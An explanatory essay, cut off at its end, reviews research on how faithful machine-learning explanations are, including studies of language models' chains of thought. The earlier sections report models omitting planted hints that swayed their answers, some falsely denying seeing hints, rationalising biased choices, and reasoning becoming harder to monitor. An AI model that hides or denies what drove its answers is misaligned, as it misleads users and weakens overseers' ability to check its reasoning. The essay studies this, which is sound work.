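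Suppose the bank replaces its loan model with a language model that reads each file and writes a decision with reasons. One file lists a guarantor and contains a note that the branch manager likes the applicant. The model writes, "Approved, because she has a guarantor." The reliability of this explanation depends on whether the guarantor contributed to the decision, and its coverage depends on whether the note did too. The bank can't tell from the explanation alone whether the note contributed unless it knows how often the model leaves such things out.

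### Planting a hint in the question

Researchers rarely know everything that influenced a model's answer, so they plant an influence themselves. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts in 2023 to favour one answer, for instance by attributing it to an authority. The features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

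Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. The researchers added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, or an answer placed in fake metadata. When adding a hint switched a model's answer to the hinted option, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, in 39 per cent.

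One switch to the hinted answer doesn't prove that the hint had any influence, because a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* points out that the models switched to the hinted option significantly more often than to other options. This shows that hints mattered overall, but not which switches they caused. If 30 of 100 answers switch to the hinted option and 3 switch to each of the other wrong options, then about 3 of the 30 are probably due to chance.

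Young ran a similar test on twelve openly available reasoning models, with more explicit hints, and found higher rates. The models mentioned an influential hint in 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of cases, with DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8 per cent. The rate depended partly on the type of hint. Models mentioned an answer taken from an unauthorized answer key 79.4 per cent of the time, but a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5 per cent of the time. The overall rate also depended on how mentions were counted. It was 69.7 per cent when Claude Sonnet 4 judged all 10,276 cases, and 82.6 per cent when a combination of keyword matching and three other models judged the same cases.

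Young also cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A single figure for how often a model acknowledges hints can therefore be misleading.

### What an omission implies

Suppose a bank's model approves an applicant with the explanation "because she has a guarantor", but refuses her when an auditor deletes the branch manager's note from her file. The guarantor wasn't enough for approval without the note, but the explanation could still be true if it means only that the guarantor contributed. To check, the auditor can restore the note and delete the guarantor. If the model refuses the applicant again, the guarantor contributed.

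The planted-hint experiments show that the reasons a model took from the rest of the question weren't sufficient for its answer, but they don't test whether each reason contributed. A chain of thought could give five real reasons for an answer and still fail the test because it omits the professor's hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. To find out whether text that omits a hint still plays a part in the answer, they separated two routes by which the hint could act. Let x be the question and c the chain of thought that the model writes for it. Let x_h be the question with the hint, c_h the chain of thought written for that version, and p the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions, the two effects are:

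- direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

For example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and text. Adding the hint but keeping the original text raises the probability to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Using the new text without the hint raises it from 0.10 to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. The text therefore carries much of the hint's influence, even if it never mentions the hint.

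Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had an indirect effect on the answer, through the model's written reasoning, in all three of the small models they tested and on all three sets of questions. For the metadata hint, the direct effect was usually larger than the indirect one, so the hint changed the answer mostly without going through the written reasoning, as one would expect if that reasoning only rationalized the answer.

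An indirect effect shows that the text helped produce the answer, but not that the text accurately describes how the model reached it. If the professor's opinion made the model write only about evidence for option B, the text would strongly affect the answer but would still mislead a reader who took it for an impartial comparison of the options.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50 per cent. With the metadata hint, extra attempts made little difference. These figures are rough, because the language model used to detect mentions missed about two-thirds of them. They suggest that a model can sometimes report an influence it usually leaves out, but that is little help to an applicant who gets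 only one letter from the bank.

Some models deny seeing a hint instead of just leaving it out of their account. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" although the hint demonstrably affected their answers. Researchers need to count these false denials separately, since a low mention rate could result entirely from omissions.

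### Predicting answers to altered questions

One way to test a model's explanation is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the explanation mentions it. This test is becoming less useful for new models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used planted hints much less often than earlier models did, which leaves fewer answers influenced by a hint to examine. Another approach is to test what an explanation does include by measuring its simulatability, which is how well it helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions.

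Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of real cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes/no judgement and an explanation. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

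gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 30 per cent of the possible improvement (0.06/0.20). Across the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which was 11 to 37 per cent of the possible improvement. No explanation could have achieved 100 per cent, because the models don't always answer consistently. Qwen3-32B scored 35.6 per cent, out of a maximum of 77.8 per cent given its inconsistency.

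Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 34.2 to 31.2 per cent for the Qwen 3 family, and by 1.7 to 4.3 points for other families. They interpret this difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from a model with no access to the original's internal state still provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from having a sensible reason for the answer, whichever model wrote it.

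The average also doesn't show how badly some explanations failed. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that both human participants and language models predicted a model's answers to yes/no questions better when they had its explanations. The average improvement was about 30 percentage points for a weaker predicting model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of this may reflect a greater willingness to guess, since the weaker model scored only 40.5 per cent on one set of questions without explanations, which is worse than random guessing. Reasons written after the answer helped about as much as a chain of thought written before it, so an explanation's usefulness for prediction doesn't show that it records how the model reached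 its answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that more fluent explanations don't necessarily lead to better predictions.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models whether removing a hint would change their answer. Before any special training, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, whether or not the hint had mattered. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B almost always answered no, and did so every time when the hint was the user's own opinion.

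The researchers then trained each model on tens of thousands of examples of how edits to a prompt had changed its behaviour. None of the examples targeted planted hints. After training, Qwen3-8B answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the user's opinion had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. This ability doesn't seem to depend on introspection, because in a separate comparison a different model trained on the same data predicted the original's behaviour just as well. However, Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for self-explanations, so the evidence on whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves is mixed.

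Training can also improve the chain of thought. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for mentioning a hint that had changed their answer and for not claiming that a hint had influenced them when it hadn't. A model that read the chains of thought became 35 points better at detecting the influence of hints, but its predictions improved by only 2 points for more general changes to the question. A model can apparently learn to report planted hints without getting much better at explaining its answers.

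### When the steps have to be written down

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that most planted hints are too easy. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is (A)" without writing anything down, so there is little reason for the hint to appear in its chain of thought. If the model has to write intermediate steps to work out an answer, some trace of those steps has to appear there.

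METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025, tested this argument with difficult mathematics questions. The models had failed each question all ten times they tried it, so a correct answer almost certainly came from a planted clue. The 131 clues ranged from trivial ones to small puzzles, such as adding 4,002 to the number of characters in a Latin phrase. METR estimated how likely each model was to solve a clue without writing any steps, and treated the clue as requiring a chain of thought if the probability was 1 per cent or less.

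In 21,272 runs with clues that required a chain of thought, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue. Omissions were common with trivial clues, but a second model that read the chain of thought without seeing the clue could usually tell that there had been one. Across all the clues, it detected 99.3 per cent of cases, with false alarms in 3.8 per cent of runs without a clue. Detection probably worked because a text that reaches the right answer to a very hard problem without solving it looks suspicious.

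Under METR's standard, a model passes if it either writes out the steps or mentions the clue. A model that received the clue "7 + 8 × 2", worked through the sum and falsely described where the numbers came from would pass. The result is therefore good evidence that models write out the steps, but weaker evidence that what they say about the source of those steps is true. METR also had to use a prompt it calls rather unnatural to make the models use the clues reliably, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85 per cent of the time. The rate of omissions in ordinary use could be different.

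A language model's written reasoning is least reliable for detecting simple influences on its answer. A bank's model may need to write down its calculations to combine three years of account statements, but it doesn't need to write anything down to favour an applicant a manager likes or to react to an applicant's name.

Even long, careful reasoning can rationalize an answer that something else determined. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although the same principle would have required it to continue.

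Karvonen and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B, when explaining a piece of code, usually traced a function's arithmetic correctly but then gave the wrong range for its output in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The names influenced the model's conclusion more than its written steps did.

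*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also looked for such problems without planting hints. Hase and Potts describe one of its tests, which reverses a comparison, for example by asking whether A is less than B and then whether B is greater than A. Both questions have the same right answer, so if a model produces arguments for different answers, at least one of the arguments is wrong.

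Researchers can check whether a model needed its written reasoning by removing it. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that omitted an influential hint, replaced them with three dots and asked for the answer again. In two larger models, up to 72 per cent of the answers changed when the hint consisted of black squares marking an option. Almost none changed with the metadata hint, except for one model on one set of questions. METR's argument is much stronger for answers that change in this test. But a model might need written steps to argue for a conclusion that a bias had already selected. Difficulty therefore makes the steps more likely to appear, but doesn't guarantee that they will include the reason the model argued for that side.

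Fewer tasks also require written steps as models learn to do more without them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra's design repeats some of its internal computation, and Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes fears that other companies will extend this approach until people can't see a model's reasoning steps at all. METR's 2025 figures may therefore be too optimistic for newer models.

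### Measuring when silence is informative

A model's silence about a factor is informative only if the model mentions the factor more often when it matters than when it doesn't. Let π be the share of answers in which the factor matters, t the rate at which the model mentions it in those answers, and f the rate at which it mentions it in the others. If the model doesn't mention the factor, the probability that it mattered is

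π(1 − t) / [π(1 − t) + (1 − π)(1 − f)].

Karvonen and colleagues measured both rates by asking Qwen3.5-397B why it had given an answer and checking whether it cited the hint. They did this before and after training the model on explanations of its own behaviour. The last two columns below give the results of the formula and the matching one for mentions, assuming the hint matters in 10 per cent of answers.

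| Hint | Cited when it mattered | Cited when it didn't | Chance it mattered, if not cited | Chance it mattered, if cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's opinion, before training | 0% | 0% | 10% | – |
| User's opinion, after training | 61% | 31% | 6% | 18% |
| Exam hints, before training | 38% | 3% | 7% | 58% |
| Exam hints, after training | 70% | 29% | 4% | 21% |

Before training, the model never cited the user's opinion, so the lack of a mention was no evidence of whether that opinion had influenced the answer. Training made such omissions somewhat more informative. But it also led the model to cite exam hints that hadn't affected its answers, so its mentions of hints became less reliable even as it mentioned a larger share of the influential ones. With a false-mention rate of 3 per cent, the model would have to cite influential hints more than 91 per cent of the time to bring the chance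 that an unmentioned hint had influenced the answer below 1 per cent.

In practice, the rates that matter are those for influences that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues' method could supply the cases. It finds unexpected behaviour in real conversations and edits the prompts to identify which features caused it, for one or two dollars per investigation. Researchers could then check how often the model's original text mentioned the features that caused the behaviour, and how often it mentioned plausible ones that didn't. They would need separate rates for each kind of influence, and for tasks that the model can and can't do without written steps.

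The bank could run this test on its own files by deleting managers' notes and repeating the decisions. Suppose it found 59 randomly sampled cases in which deleting the note reversed the decision, and the model's original explanation mentioned the note in all of them. The bank could then be 95 per cent confident that the model's explanations omit a note that changes the decision less than 5 per cent of the time. If the explanations also rarely mentioned notes that made no difference, the absence of a note from an explanation would be good evidence that it hadn't affected the decision.

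## Whether the broad definition is too general to test or compare methods

The bank could test its language model's explanations because it had decided to look for one influence, the manager's note, and had set an acceptable rate of omissions. Ross and colleagues define an explanation as reliable information about a model's implicit decision rules for a given prediction. But their definition doesn't specify which question an explanation should answer, who will use it, which inputs it covers or how often it may be wrong. Critics conclude that the definition is too general to use for testing a method or comparing two methods.

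### What the definition lets in

A file of all a network's weights meets the definition, since the weights determine every decision the network makes. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *ALMANACS* that such a file would also count as an explanation in their formal framework. Someone could use it to predict the model perfectly while understanding very little.

A single recorded decision also counts as an explanation under the broad definition. The statement "The model approved an applicant with a guarantor, a low income and high debt" is true and rules out every decision rule that would have refused that applicant. There are only 256 possible rules for turning three yes/no facts into a yes/no decision, so we can easily count how many are consistent with each true statement about the loan model.

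| True statement about the loan model | Rules still possible, of 256 |
|---|---|
| "Income sometimes affects the decision" | 240 |
| One recorded decision | 128 |
| "A guarantor is enough for approval" | 16 |
| "Approve if G or (I and D)" | 1 |

All four statements are perfectly reliable, and the definition sets no minimum on how much a statement must rule out. The count doesn't measure usefulness either. An applicant with a high income, low debt and no guarantor learns nothing about her own case from the statement about guarantors, but she could learn what to expect from one recorded decision about someone exactly like her.

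The critics are right that a researcher who says only that a new method "produces explanations", in the 2017 sense, has claimed almost nothing, but it is less clear that this is a fault in the definition.

### An old complaint

Researchers were complaining about vague terms before the broad definition appeared. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, trace these complaints to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) and Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Both papers tried to clarify the field's definitions and aims because researchers disagreed about both. Doshi-Velez also helped write the broad definition in 2017, so at least one researcher saw no conflict between defining explanation broadly and evaluating it strictly. She and Kim proposed three kinds of evaluation: tests with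 experts doing real tasks, tests with lay people doing simplified tasks, and measures that involve no people.

Leavitt and Morcos applied the complaint to hypotheses rather than definitions. Suppose a heat map of a cat photograph highlights the ears, and a researcher concludes that the network recognises cats by their ears. The heat map alone doesn't test that conclusion, though it may be true. They wanted researchers to say in advance what they would expect to see if the claim were true and if it were false. They also warned that a vivid picture can make people feel strongly that they understand, whether or not it is accurate. In one of their examples, a neuron responds most strongly to random static, but a method that generates its "optimal" input may produce a plain grey square.

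They didn't reject intuition. An untested heat map can legitimately suggest a hypothesis to test in another way, provided nobody mistakes the map for a result.

### What researchers publish and what practitioners can check

Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed 617 papers to assess the field's progress by 2026. They found that 77 per cent proposed a new method, but only 11 per cent formally defined what they meant by explainability or interpretability. While 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, only 11 per cent included a study with users.

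The 11 per cent figure for definitions is rough. The researchers used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched their own in 88 per cent of 25 spot checks. If it was wrong about definitions 12 per cent of the time, the true share could be anywhere from about 1 to 23 per cent. The model also recorded only what papers claimed, and a paper can state a clear goal without formal mathematics, as Moshkovitz and colleagues accept. The main finding probably still holds, because a further check of papers from 2025 found formal definitions in none of those at a computer-vision conference and in 3.6 per cent of those at a language-processing one.

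Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners found a similar gap in practice. Among the difficulties respondents reported, 44.1 per cent didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5 per cent didn't know which method to choose. But 76.5 per cent said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. About 70 per cent of the respondents were academics. The sample was also small: even if it had been random, the true value of the 44.1 per cent figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 29 and 61 per cent.

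The most common check, used by 44.1 per cent of respondents, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge. This is a poor test of whether an explanation describes the model accurately. A correct explanation of the pneumonia model would have shown that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and doctors would have rejected it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist for new papers:

- a precise definition of the goal
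- claims that some experiment could refute
- a test of faithfulness that fits the goal
- a concrete use
- an evaluation with people in the intended setting

They also answer three objections to putting foundations first. The first is that existing methods are too flawed to build on and should be replaced. They reply that clear goals and tests would apply to future methods as well. The second is that quick experiments help practitioners now. They agree but think this view is short-sighted, since clear principles could prevent years of work on dead ends. The third is that theory can come later, as it did in deep learning. Their reply to this one is the most persuasive, because people building neural networks could see accuracy improve without a theory, while people building explanation methods usually have no comparable signal.

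In one exception, Ross and colleagues penalised a network for using the decoy patches and its test accuracy recovered, which was a clear signal. They didn't need a stricter definition of explanation, because they chose a task in which a wrong answer would show. The checklist's example of good practice is similar. Moshkovitz and colleagues praise research on counterfactual explanations for its precise objective, which is to find the smallest change that alters a prediction. That objective defines one kind of explanation without narrowing the general term.

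### Explanations of a scrambled network

A test can be useful even if people disagree about what an explanation is. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is based on a requirement that almost everyone would accept, which is that an explanation of what a network has learned should be different for a network that hasn't learned it.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. After each step, it compared new heat maps with the originals. Maps from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random.

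In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the method's maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in an image without using the network.

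Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and a simpler one that multiplies each gradient by the input value, gave mixed results. The original bird was still visible in their maps after much of the network had been scrambled, but the signs of the scores lost all correlation with the originals almost at once. Someone looking only at the maps would have missed this change.

In the loan example, suppose the bank's software highlights every "yes" in an application. The highlight looks sensible for an applicant with a guarantor, but it would look the same if the bank replaced its model with a random one, so the software fails the test. Now suppose the software instead highlights a field chosen by the last digit of one of the model's weights. It could pass, because its output would change with the weights, but the highlight would be worthless as an explanation. Any explanation of what a model has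 learned must pass this test, but passing is very weak evidence that the explanation is true.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of sanity checks depend on the images. The researchers built pictures containing more than one object and trained networks to classify them by a particular one. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. Both it and the plain gradient passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer one to the other. When a picture contains a single digit on a black background, a map has little else to highlight, which may be why so many maps of such pictures look alike. The 2018 result is therefore solid evidence against using Guided Backpropagation to debug a network on images like those, but it doesn't prove that the method's maps never depend on the model.

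### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one attribution method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a loan refusal where a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

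Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. They measured how many of the top features two methods shared, whether those features had the same rank and sign, and how well the full rankings matched. For a network trained on news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10 per cent of the top 11 words. For photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

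Some of these measures are easier to satisfy than they look. The COMPAS data had seven features, and the comparison used each method's top five. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, and two random sets share 71 per cent of their features on average, so high agreement on that measure is no evidence that either method is right.

Disagreement between two methods doesn't show that either is wrong. For the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 10, the gradient is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so it ranks x₁ first. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 3 and 10, which ranks x₂ first. Both rankings are correct because a small change in x₁ affects the output more than the same change in x₂, but x₂ contributes more to the output of 13.

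Krishna and colleagues' results on tabular data fit this account. Plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of the input, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. But the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. Much of the disagreement among gradient methods may therefore arise because they measure different things that are all called "feature importance". Krishna and colleagues also suggest another possible cause: complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may make different errors.

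Practitioners had no good way to tell these cases apart. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. They need to know what each ranking measures. A broad definition of explanation doesn't give them that information, and neither would a narrow one that declared one ranking to be the real explanation.

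### Whether people can predict the model

Very different methods can be compared if people use them for the same task. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used simulatability, a test proposed by Doshi-Velez and Kim. They had 32 students predict the outputs of two networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that classified people's incomes from census data. The students worked with LIME, anchors or one of three other kinds of explanation.

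In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions, then predicted its output for new inputs. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and made another round of predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the network's output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of the input.

Hase and Bansal fixed several problems in earlier studies. Students never had to predict the network's output on an example they had seen explained, because many explanations give that output away. The network was right and wrong equally often, so nobody could succeed just by knowing the correct answer. Students first made predictions without explanations, which provided a baseline.

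LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8. Explanations that pointed to a similar typical case raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. None of the other 18 results was statistically significant. If no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 comparisons would still look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the two significant results are weak evidence that either method helps. Most of the margins were around 10 points, so the study could also have missed useful effects from the other methods. The students' ratings of the explanations did not seem to predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test.

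One of these controls, the requirement that students make a prediction for every input, puts partial explanations at a disadvantage. Hase and Bansal included it to avoid favouring explanations that covered very few cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin had counted only the cases in which people thought they could predict. An anchor is meant to help people recognise when it doesn't apply, and a test with no option to abstain doesn't measure that. Both designs are valid, but Hase and Bansal's measures accuracy over all inputs, while the earlier one measures reliability and coverage separately.

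ALMANACS replaced the students with GPT-4 so that researchers could test many more explanations. Mills and colleagues wrote yes/no questions on twelve topics, such as moral dilemmas and hiring, and avoided questions with an objectively correct answer. Otherwise an "explanation" that taught calculus would help someone predict a model that was good at calculus, without containing any information about the model. GPT-4 received ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations, then predicted the model's answer to a question with new details. Averaged over the topics, no explanation method led to better predictions than giving GPT-4 no explanations. Its predictions did improve when it received explanations known to be true, so it could use good ones.

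The ALMANACS result is from 2023 and concerns two small models. Mayne and colleagues found in 2026 that newer models' explanations did improve prediction, but the newer models may not be the only reason for the difference. In the 2026 study, the predictor judged a case very similar to the explained one, while in ALMANACS it had to infer a general pattern from explanations of other questions. An explanation could easily help with the first task but not the second, because the second requires it to apply to a much wider range of cases.

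### Trusting an explanation when methods agree

If nobody knows the correct explanation, agreement between methods might serve instead. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, compare this to science, where a result is more credible if researchers obtain it by several routes with different sources of error. They require two methods with the same goal to give nearly the same explanation. If X(z) is one method's explanation of an input and its output, and X̂(z) is the other's, then

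d(X(z), φ(X̂(z))) < ε,

where φ converts one format into the other, d measures the difference and ε is a tolerance that depends on the context.

Schuster and Boge admit that all the methods may agree and still be wrong. They therefore also require each method individually to give similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for clearly different cases. In their view, Guided Backpropagation violates this requirement because it is insensitive to randomizing the model's weights, and Rudin's nearly identical maps for a husky and a flute violate it too.

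Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each method answers a yes/no question correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64 per cent of cases and both are wrong in 4 per cent, so when they agree they are right 94 per cent of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree but are right only 80 per cent of the time.

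Attribution methods can easily share errors. SHAP and Integrated Gradients with a midpoint baseline give the same misleading negative score for debt to the applicant with a guarantor, a high income and high debt. They agree because both average over inputs that differ from hers, and both must make their scores add up to the same total. If she took this agreement as confirmation, she would become more confident in the mistaken belief that her debt matters. The added requirement wouldn't catch the error, because on the smooth version of the loan formula both methods give similar scores to similar applicants and clearly different ones to applicants the model refuses.

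The proposal also rejects correct explanations. An applicant with all three advantages has two minimal sufficient reasons, {G} and {I, D}. If two programs with the same goal each report a different one, neither explanation counts as robust, although both come with a proof. A single program can fail in a similar way. If it reports {I, D} for this applicant and {G} for one who differs only in having high debt, it gives two very similar approved applicants correct explanations that have nothing in common.

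Schuster and Boge favour pluralism about explanations, so they might allow φ to treat the two reasons as equivalent, or they might apply the requirement only to methods that list every sufficient reason. With either change, someone would have to specify which differences matter for the question.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods agree more about them. If this worked by making the model simpler, the agreement would be justified. But a bank that had trained its model this way could no longer present the agreement as independent evidence.

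Schuster and Boge offer no experiments and say that researchers still have to find out how strongly robustness correlates with correctness, using cases where the correct explanation is known. Until then, disagreement between methods is more informative than agreement. If two methods give incompatible answers to the same precise question, at least one is wrong, and researchers should run the model to find out which.

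### Treating an explanation as a hypothesis

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, define an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language about what a model does. The hypothesis must predict the model's output on a stated range of inputs. On this definition, a heat map is only a measurement. They also want explanations to be open to criticism, hard to alter without losing their predictive power, and independent of the proposer's authority.

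They tried this on a model that predicts risk from microscope images of colorectal cancer. They assembled an explanation from earlier analyses of the model: aggressive tumour tissue and invasion of the surrounding fat raise the risk score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. They then slid a small window across the images to show one feature at a time, and observed the score.

The score rose when fat cells mixed with tumour came into view, as the explanation predicted. But it also rose when healthy glands appeared, and the researchers often saw very high scores for glands. It rose in one place as immune cells appeared, although many other regions with immune cells scored low. Moving the window also removes tissue from the opposite edge, so these experiments don't fully isolate the cause of each change. They did reveal problems that weren't found in the original analyses.

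Schirris and colleagues compared whole explanations by having the language model GPT-4o describe 132 tissue patches and use each explanation to predict whether the cancer model would score each patch high or low. The table shows how well the predictions did with each explanation, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Explanation given to GPT-4o | All 132 patches | 29 most extreme patches |
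|---|---|---|
| Camels score high, cows score low | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Immune cells score high, tumour scores low | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour scores high, immune cells score low | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The full detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The nonsense explanation did about as well as chance, and the reversed one did much worse, so the test can detect a bad explanation. But the detailed explanation did no better than the crude one. Its extra claims may be right but irrelevant to a choice between high and low, or GPT-4o may be unable to use them. The test also used only one model and a small set of hand-picked patches.

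A single contrary patch would refute the claim that immune cells always lower the score. It would hardly matter to the claim that they usually do, which nobody can refute until someone defines "usually." For claims about a model's internal faults, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly requires a researcher to identify a stable internal cause, predict what will happen when she changes it, and state what would count as success or failure.

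Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, had already shown how to replace "usually" with numbers. In their example, a model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the word "memorable" in one review got a SHAP score of 0.48. That score might suggest that the model gives strongly positive words high scores. They tested this with the rule that any word more positive than "memorable" should score at least 0.48. The rule covered 1.6 per cent of the words in the data and was right for 3.1 per cent of those.

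Widening the predicted range to between −0.01 and 1 made the rule right 90 per cent of the time, but it then predicted very little. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah therefore measure "sharpness" alongside coverage and validity (their term for reliability). Sharpness is the chance that a random word's score would fall outside the predicted range. Widening the range reduced it from 99.8 per cent to 28.6 per cent. Measuring sharpness addresses the trivial truths that the broad definition allows, since a statement that fits almost any model has almost no sharpness. But their rules describe SHAP scores, so even a perfect rule could repeat anything misleading in those scores.

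### Turning a loose explanation into a test

Defenders of the broad definition can argue that it doesn't have to provide a test itself, just as the word "medicine" doesn't. "Medicine" covers both aspirin and insulin, and no trial could establish which is the better medicine, but researchers can compare particular drugs for a particular illness without first narrowing the word. The definition of "explanation" also sets no threshold for "reliable", but anyone testing an explanation can choose one.

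Suppose the bank has replaced its loan model with a network that uses exact incomes and debts, and tells an applicant, "You were approved because of your guarantor." As it stands, nobody could refute this. It could mean that the guarantor was enough, that it was necessary, or that it helped a little. The bank can fill in what the definition leaves open:

| Left open | The bank's choice |
|---|---|
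| Question | Would a different income or debt have reversed the approval? |
| Recipient | An approved applicant considering a lower-paid job |
| Scope | Applications with a guarantor, with incomes and debts as they occur in last year's files |
| Tolerated error | The network refuses fewer than 1 in 100 |

The explanation now reads: "With a guarantor, fewer than 1 in 100 applications like those we received last year would be refused, whatever their income and debt." To test it, the bank draws 299 pairs of incomes and debts at random from the files, adds a guarantor to each, and runs the network. If the network approves all 299, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that the claim is true. To allow for one refusal, the bank has to plan for 473 runs from the start.

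The bank also needs a baseline for comparison, as Leavitt and Morcos demand. If the network approves almost everyone, "applicants born on a Tuesday are approved" would pass the same test. So the bank should run the 299 applications again without a guarantor. In the original loan model, all four combinations with a guarantor led to approval and only one of the four without did, so the guarantor made a difference.

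These runs test whether the statement is true, but not whether applicants understand it. To test understanding, the bank could show the statement to half of a group of applicants and ask all of them whether a pay cut would have led the bank to refuse their loan. A true statement could fail this test if, for instance, people read it as a promise about future loans. The bank would then know to rewrite the statement rather than change the model.

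In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) proposed that every explanation method should come with a document that records such choices. It would list whether the method covers one prediction, a group or the whole model, who the audience is, what the explanation is for, and what the method assumes. It would also include a warning when an explanation isn't causal, and describe how the developers validated the method. A fact sheet isn't a test, but it contains information other people need to design one. Moshkovitz and colleagues' figures suggest that researchers seldom volunteer this information, and the broad definition gives them no reason to, so a journal or regulator that wanted it would have to ask for it separately.

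### Which comparisons make sense

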